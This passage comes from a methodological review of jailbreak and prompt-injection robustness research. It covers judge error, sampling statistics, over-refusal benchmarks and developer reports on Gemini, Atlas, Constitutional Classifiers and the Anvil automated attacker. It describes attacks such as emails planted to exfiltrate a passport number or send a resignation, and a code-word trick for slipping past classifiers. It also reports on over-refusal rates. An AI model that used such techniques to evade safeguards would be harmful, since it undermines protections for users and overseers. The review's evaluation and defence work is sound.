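To test the judges, five people rated each of 1,361 answers, and the researchers took the median rating as correct. The first two columns use a scale from 0 to 1. The last shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement:

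| Judge | Average overstatement of harm | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, instructions | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The best judges were less accurate on answers that people rated at least partly harmful, with an average error of 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.20 for the StrongREJECT instructions.

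Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 of them to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that any change in its scores had to come from a change in ability rather than in willingness to answer. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

Training can also make the answers that jailbreaks still obtain less useful. For *Training with Honeypots* (2026), six outside safety researchers rated how usable jailbroken answers were on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding honeypot training to a Qwen3-8B model with circuit breakers lowered the average from 1.95 to 0.84, partly because the model refused more often and partly because its other answers were less useful. A yes-or-no success rate can miss the reduced usefulness of those other answers.

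### Judges on unfamiliar text

Developers usually validate judges on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, but attacks can produce much stranger text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering four models and five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

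The two tests measured different things, which may explain why this result looks much worse than Souly's. In the later study, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, which removed most plain refusals, and these are easy to judge. The labellers also counted willingness to help as harmful, even if the instructions would not work. Together the studies suggest that good judges can recognise a refusal but are unreliable on doubtful answers. After successful adversarial training, doubtful answers may be most of what a judge flags.

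If $t$ is the true share of harmful answers, $f$ the share of harmless answers that a judge wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of harmful answers that it misses, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured}=(1-m)\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 human-labelled examples and found a false-alarm rate of $f=2.3\%$ and a miss rate of $m=23.6\%$. With those error rates, a true rate of harmful answers of 50% would be measured as 39%, and a true rate of 2% as 3.8%. A defence that cut the true rate from 50% to 2% would therefore appear to have cut it about tenfold instead of 25-fold, and more than half of the remaining recorded successes would be false alarms. The judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a defence could look better because its failures had moved from cybersecurity to biology.

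The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used less accurate judges, which missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark therefore grades each system against a fixed reference instead of by absolute rates. This helps if the judges make the same errors on both systems, but adversarial training may change those errors along with the model's style. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges wrongly flagged answers from circuit-breaker models more often than those from other models.

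An answer's tone can also affect how judge models rate its safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference about which answer was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. This bias may inflate the safety scores of a model trained to refuse with phrases like "Sorry, I can't do that".

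Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. The sample should include answers the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, so that the experimenter can estimate how many failures the judge missed. The defended and undefended models need separate samples, since the judge's errors may differ between them.

### Asking the same question many times

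Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=1\%$, this is 63% after 100 attempts. A test that takes one answer per request would report 1%.

The average success rate per attempt does not determine how many requests will succeed after many attempts. If 1% of requests always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average is 1%, and 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of requests. For a given average, the success rate after many attempts is highest when every request is equally vulnerable. An experimenter therefore needs to record results for each request, not just the average.

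Many studies avoid random variation between answers to the same request by using greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, so Beyer's group recommends testing with realistic sampling settings.

Nguyen's group sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, an old model, 100 times each. According to the Qwen3 judge, no request succeeded with a single answer, but 50% succeeded at least once in 100 answers. A rough check by hand gave 42%. Phrase search gave 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent.

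False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers at random, it will flag at least one answer in a set of 100 about 90% of the time, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much false alarms can affect Best-of-N results. On the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model, the success rate per answer was 4.4%, 0.3% or 0.12%, depending on which of three sets of labels the researchers used. On the 20 most resistant requests, nearly all the successes the main judge reported were false.

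In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Reading the flagged answers is better still, and should be practical when the defence is strong because there should be few of them.

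### Harmful answers behind a refusal

Two models can both refuse under greedy decoding while giving very different probabilities to other answers. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this without waiting for a harmful answer to turn up by chance. Starting from a prompt $x$, they followed up to two of the most probable next tokens at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 possible openings. A judge then labelled each opening, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones:

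$$H(x)=\sum_{y\in T(x)} J(x,y)\prod_{t=1}^{8}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of openings, $J$ is 1 if the judge labels an opening harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it. If a model refuses with probability 0.7 and has two harmful openings with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding produces a refusal, but $H$ is 0.3.

The researchers tested four models on 100 requests, first in plain form and then in 18 jailbreak templates. All four had a success rate of 0% on plain requests under greedy decoding:

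| Model | $H$, plain requests | Requests broken by any template | Highest $H$ over the templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Harmful openings were about 100 times as probable from Mistral-7B as from Llama, but greedy decoding showed no difference between the two. Measuring this probability also revealed differences between models on which the templates had succeeded for every request.

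Eight tokens can hold little harmful information, so $H$ mostly measures how likely a model is to begin complying. A model that starts to comply and then stops, as Adversarial Self-Distillation trains models to do, could have a high $H$ and still be safe. The search also discards less probable openings, so it can miss harmful responses that begin with them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked the measure by sampling 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts per model and scoring them with a different judge. Prompts with a higher $H$ tended to draw harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. All those prompts used jailbreak templates, so this check does not cover Mistral's figure for plain requests. None of the models had adversarial training added. The measure would be most useful for comparing a model before and after training when ordinary sampling finds no failures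 in either version.

### How much a small test can show

Public collections usually contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many studies use only some of them. If an attack succeeds on 4 of 100 requests against one model and 9 of 100 against another, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.6% to 9.8% and 4.8% to 16.2% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Even if the four requests that succeeded against the first model were among the nine that succeeded against the second, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take roughly 380 requests per model if each model were tested on different requests.

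A result of zero needs an interval too. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

as the 95% upper bound. When Xhonneux and colleagues found no successful PAIR attacks on 40 requests for one of their models, the true rate could still have been about 7%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Asking 30 requests 100 times each would not be enough to show this for new requests, because answers to the same request are not independent evidence about other requests. The bound also covers only prompts chosen in the same way as the test prompts, and a new attacker may choose very different ones.

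These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which was large in *MixAT*'s over-refusal scores. Testing more requests would not measure that variation, so some of the budget should go to repeating the training.

Small tests are still useful when the effect is large. The adaptive attack on R2D2 succeeded on all 50 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate has a lower end of about 93%. Beyer and colleagues accept this and suggest using a small, fixed set during development and the full collection for the main claims.

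### Harmless requests and contaminated tests

Over-refusal tests have the same problems of size and judgment. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 answered about 232 of the harmless requests correctly and Claude about 222. That difference has a p-value of 0.12, so XSTest was too small to establish that o1 refused less.

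Larger collections exist, but some include requests that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse. One example is a request for how to write an email resembling a phishing attempt in order to understand the warning signs. Beyer's group prefers the 1,306 harmless requests in the CoCoNot collection, which resemble those in XSTest. Testing a model on them takes little compute because each request needs only one answer and no attack search.

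Any test becomes less informative if its prompts, or similar ones, appear in training, as XSTest's did for circuit breakers and refusal-feature training. The wording of harmful answers can also contaminate a test, because many training examples begin with "Sure, here's" and GCG is often set to elicit that same opening. Beyer and colleagues found that models trained with circuit breakers, altered embeddings or altered activations gave this opening an extremely low probability even after a harmless request for a blog post. This may help explain why GCG worked better against circuit breakers once researchers gave it other targets.

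The judge is another possible source of contamination. Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT both to select training prompts and to score the final test. If the judge wrongly flagged some harmless answers, the prompts that produced them could enter the training set, and the model would learn to avoid those kinds of answers as well as harmful ones. Using a different judge for the final test would reduce this risk.

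### Comparisons at equal usefulness and equal cost

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing at random. If it refuses half of all requests, the success rate of a single-attempt attack falls from 60% to 30%, but compliance with harmless requests also halves. A useful defence has to lower attack success more than random refusal does at the same level of harmless-request compliance. To test this, the experimenter can train several versions of each defence with different weights on the retain set, plot attack success against compliance with harmless requests, and compare defences where compliance is equal. Hu's comparison with ordinary embedding training came close to this because both Llama models had the same XSTest compliance.

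Hu and colleagues also gave all the defences they trained the same number of weight updates. They tuned the settings on ordinary embedding training and reused them for their own method, so it gained no advantage from extra tuning. But matching the updates did not equalise the computing, because their method also had to generate and filter its prompts before training.

Changing the attack budget can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that places it in a fictional scenario. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer. When both attacks could use at most five answers, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the fictional scenario on 66%. The five-answer limit also reduced rewriting from five starting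 points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Attacks that generate the same number of answers can still use different amounts of computing. By Beyer's count, GCG with default settings needs at least four times as many forward passes per request as PAIR, excluding the computing used for judging. Beyer's group proposes fixing either the computing budget or the success rate and comparing the other. A test of a defence can therefore give the attacker the same budget against each model, or measure how much computing the attacker needs to reach a given success rate, as Ehghaghi's group did.

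### Shared toolkits and simpler tests

Small programming choices also change the results. Llama 2 begins every reply with an invisible whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues included that token in GCG's target, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 63% when they left it out. On Llama-3.1-8B, reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision gave success rates between 71% and 85%, and leaving out the system prompt gave 47%.

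Shared toolkits reduce this kind of variation. HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide standard requests and judges, and AdversariaLLM provides common implementations of attacks, which Hu's group used in its tests. However, an error in a shared program can affect all the studies that use it. Beyer's group found that HarmBench and a popular GCG implementation often failed to exclude tokens that a user could not type. Using a toolkit also doesn't ensure that an attack suits a new defence or that the toolkit's judge works on the defended model's answers.

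Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose some simpler tests. One could require a model to avoid a fixed list of slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another could use a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists, so a failed search would reveal a weakness in the attack method. They also recommend testing each kind of harm separately. HarmBench, for example, includes copyright violations, which some developers never trained their models to avoid, so a poor combined score can reflect a developer's choice of rules as well as weak resistance to attacks.

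The main objection to simple tests, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that they can miss the failures that matter in use. People discovered the past-tense and polite-wording weaknesses by studying realistic requests, and a search for a secret key might never have found them. Realistic re-tests are also more practical than Schwinn's group feared. The group expected few outsiders to re-test language-model defences because the attacks take so many resources, but Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences within eight months. A new experiment could include both simple and realistic tests. If a defence passed the slur-list test but seemed to fail on realistic requests, people would need to read the flagged answers to find out whether the defence had failed or the judge had misgraded them.

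## Developers' reports on deployed systems

In 2023 Meta repeatedly red-teamed and fine-tuned its Llama 2 chat models to make their answers safer. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since published accounts of adversarial training against prompt injection, which is a different failure from a jailbreak. A model that refuses every harmful request can still follow an instruction in an email to forward a password, since sending a message is not harmful in itself. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI accounts therefore don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, although some of the methods apply to both.

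### Gemini 2.5

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether text planted in an email or a calendar event could make Google's Gemini send a user's passport number to an attacker. The attacker cannot see the user's conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The attack success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which the best text found makes Gemini send the number.

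Three search methods generated the attacks. TAP rewrites a text in response to the target's answers. Actor-Critic works similarly, but a second model suggests improvements based on the target's probabilities. Beam Search appends random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. The researchers gave another model the successful texts and had it write many thousands of variations.

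To get the desired answers, Gemini's developers ran it on the same conversations with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate model then saw only the user's request and Gemini's answer, and discarded answers that didn't follow from the request. The remaining answers were close to what Gemini would normally write, so training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities. Adversarial Self-Distillation gets its training signal in a similar way, from a copy of the model that doesn't see the attack.

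Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also trained it against attacks with reinforcement learning. New searches against the Flash version gave these attack success rates:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
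| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included examples from all three search methods and covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The calendar results therefore measure protection on a new tool, but not against a new kind of attack.

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six comparisons. Beam Search accounts for 60% of the total drop, and without it the average is 29 points. Its success rate of zero may partly reflect a limited query budget, because the same search against Gemini 2.0 had needed 125,188 queries. TAP worked almost as well as before on the calendar tool, and found its best text with half as many queries (2,160 instead of 4,320).

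The table compares two generations of model, and no version of Gemini 2.5 was trained without the adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack with readable text, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following injected ones. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. But other differences between the generations may also have made Gemini 2.5 harder to attack, and separating these effects would require training a version without the adversarial examples.

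Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools that were absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team points out that testing only with these older attacks would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

A simple warning in the prompt did more than the training against TAP, the most successful attack. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, compared with 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without the warning. However, the warning tells the model never to reveal private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to share it with someone they trust.

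The paper cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's LMArena score of 1392 as evidence that the training did not harm general ability. LMArena ranks models by people's preferences between answers, and the score was level with those of other top models. This shows that the finished model was competitive, but not whether it would have scored higher without the adversarial examples. The description of the fine-tuning also omits details needed to repeat the experiment, including the number of examples, their share of the training data and the reward used in reinforcement learning.

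An experimenter working on jailbreaks could copy how the team produced its desired answers, used different tools in training and testing, and ran new searches for attacks after training. The success rates are less transferable because jailbreaks are easier to search for: many different answers count as a successful jailbreak, whereas an injection has to produce one particular action with the right data in it.

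### OpenAI's trained attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the draft, several times if necessary.

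The internal attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports, and that some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, a planted email tells the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the resignation instead.

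The company trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. This is adversarial training in the strict sense, applied to a product. The attacker also learns, as in the academic work on training attacker and defender together.

OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased. The company did show the updated agent detecting an injection and flagging it to the user. OpenAI says it used the resignation attack to harden Atlas, so blocking that attack would be weak evidence that the agent can block new ones. The update also strengthened the safeguards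 around the model, so any improvement is harder to attribute to the training.

The post shows that adversarial training with a learned attacker is practical for a large commercial agent. An experimenter could copy the simulator, but would have to choose the reward, the number of attacks, the mix of training data and how often to retrain the attacker. The post also does not mention holding out any attacks for testing.

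### Classifiers around Claude

Anthropic has published more about training the filters around its models than about training the models themselves against jailbreaks. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check the conversation and block harmful exchanges, chiefly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Written rules define which content is allowed. According to a passage of the original paper quoted in Willison's *Constitutional Classifiers*, these rules guide the generation of synthetic training examples, so the developers can adapt the system to a new threat by changing the rules.

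This method is only partly adversarial training, because the examples come from a description of what is forbidden, and a developer can produce them before anyone has found a failure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test for which the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. Without the classifiers, the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

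HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 researchers attacked a model protected by the classifiers, in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000 for jailbreaks that worked on all or nearly all the questions, or for finding several jailbreaks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later broke the classifiers with an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each input was blocked.

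Anthropic changed its classifier's input after discovering a weakness in the original system, which evaluated prompts and answers separately. An attacker could get the model to use "food flavorings" as a code word for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human red teamers but used 50% more compute. In 2019, crowdworkers exploited a similar weakness in Dinan and colleagues' classifier, which received only the latest message of a conversation. Training on more adversarial examples helps little if the classifier's input lacks the information that makes them harmful.

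Anthropic then adopted a two-stage design to reduce the computing required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system needed a fortieth of the computing used by the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is a demanding definition of failure, because it would not count an attack that got only some of the answers, even if the attacker wanted only one.

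The same system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Small academic experiments have no comparable measure, but this overall rate is a poor measure of how often the system refuses the people most likely to be refused by mistake. If one request in a thousand came from a biology student or someone with similar needs, a classifier could refuse half of those requests and still refuse only 0.05% of the total. A test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would reveal this, so an experimenter should report the refusal rates for both that test and real traffic.

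Government testers also attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the testers' findings helped strengthen the system. The attacks are, understandably, mostly secret, so other researchers cannot test whether a new classifier would stop them.

### Anvil, an automated attacker

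By 2026 human testers were struggling to find serious failures. In one bounty programme on biological weapons, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anthropic therefore built an automated attacker called Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports that Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude, which can start from strategies that researchers supply and change their approach as the target responds.

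An October 2026 update to Anthropic's safety roadmap compared Anvil with the company's bounty hunters on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty hunters took weeks to months.

Claude sorted samples of the attacks by people and Anvil into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own. Even so, a developer who trained a model only on Anvil's attacks could miss a third of the known strategies.

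Anvil also attacked the protections against hacking. With these switched on, it typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 messages per task instead of 100 to 1,000, and its costs rose by up to 28 times. It still got past the protections in all 24 combinations of task and model, within three and a half hours each. An outsider could not easily use Claude to do the same, because the attacking model's own safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions when Anthropic turned them on.

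The most useful results for planning an experiment concern a different failure, in which a user gets a model to reveal reasoning that the company keeps hidden. Anthropic measured successive versions of a classifier against this in three ways:

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil's requests before half its sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
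| Anvil's requests before half its sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier's miss rate on fixed attacks fell almost 80-fold, but an adaptive attacker needed only 3 to 3.5 times as many requests as before. Gemini also improved more against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Results on real traffic improved too, but Anthropic cautions that it changed other protections at the same time and that Anvil does not account for all of the improvement.

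It is unclear whether Anvil's attacks were used as training data. 智东西 reports that Anthropic used the system to evaluate and improve its protections, and *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as also designing better safeguards. But a company can use such a tool to improve a classifier without training on the attacks, by comparing versions and keeping the one that resists attack longest. Anthropic's roadmap update reports the contest with the bounty hunters but doesn't mention retraining. The published results are therefore good evidence about automated attack but only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

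### An agent that designs the training

Anvil inspired Skye and Eam to try the complementary task of having an AI agent train a model to be safer. They started with a copy of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to remove its refusals. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had 12 hours and one processor. It wrote its own training examples, fine-tuned the model, studied the results and started again from the same altered copy with a better set of examples.

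The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions from XSTest and StrongREJECT. Another 337 questions from the same collections stayed hidden until it had chosen its final model. A judge graded every answer three times:

| Model | Harmful help | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Official Gemma | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Retrained by the agent | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

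The retrained model gave less harmful help than Google's own version but refused three times as many harmless requests. The experimenters had decided in advance that refusals of harmless requests could rise by at most five percentage points. The agent kept within this limit on the questions it could see, but refusals rose by 7.2 points on the hidden questions.

These figures come from about 221 harmful and 116 harmless questions, since each answer counts three times. More importantly, nobody searched for jailbreaks against the retrained model. It learned to refuse plain requests again, which is much easier than resisting an attacker. Running PAIR and a few hours of human attacks against both the official and the retrained model would show whether the agent had also made the model resistant to attacks.

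### What real traffic can measure

Only the company that deploys a model can find out how often real users get past its defences, or how often those defences interrupt ordinary work. Real attackers have their own motives and no time limit, and they face the whole system, including filters and account bans. An academic test of 100 requests on an 8-billion-parameter model reproduces none of these conditions.

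Attack success rates in real traffic are hard to interpret because the attackers change as well as the defence. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers who succeed 60% of the time, and the rest from beginners who succeed 2% of the time. The overall success rate is 31%. If the skilled attackers move to another company's model, the rate falls to 2% even though the defence has not improved. A rate of 0% is also weak evidence of a good defence if there were only a few attempts.

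Experimenters can use small open models to find out what caused an improvement. They can train the same model with and without attack data, repeat each run with different random seeds, as Dékány and colleagues did, and let outsiders attack the weights. A company is unlikely to train its flagship model several times to measure the variation between runs.

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence at moderate cost. Google DeepMind added its attack examples during fine-tuning, so it could make a comparison model by fine-tuning a second copy without them, rather than repeating all of training. It could then run the same searches against both models and publish the difference in results, even if the attacks had to stay secret.
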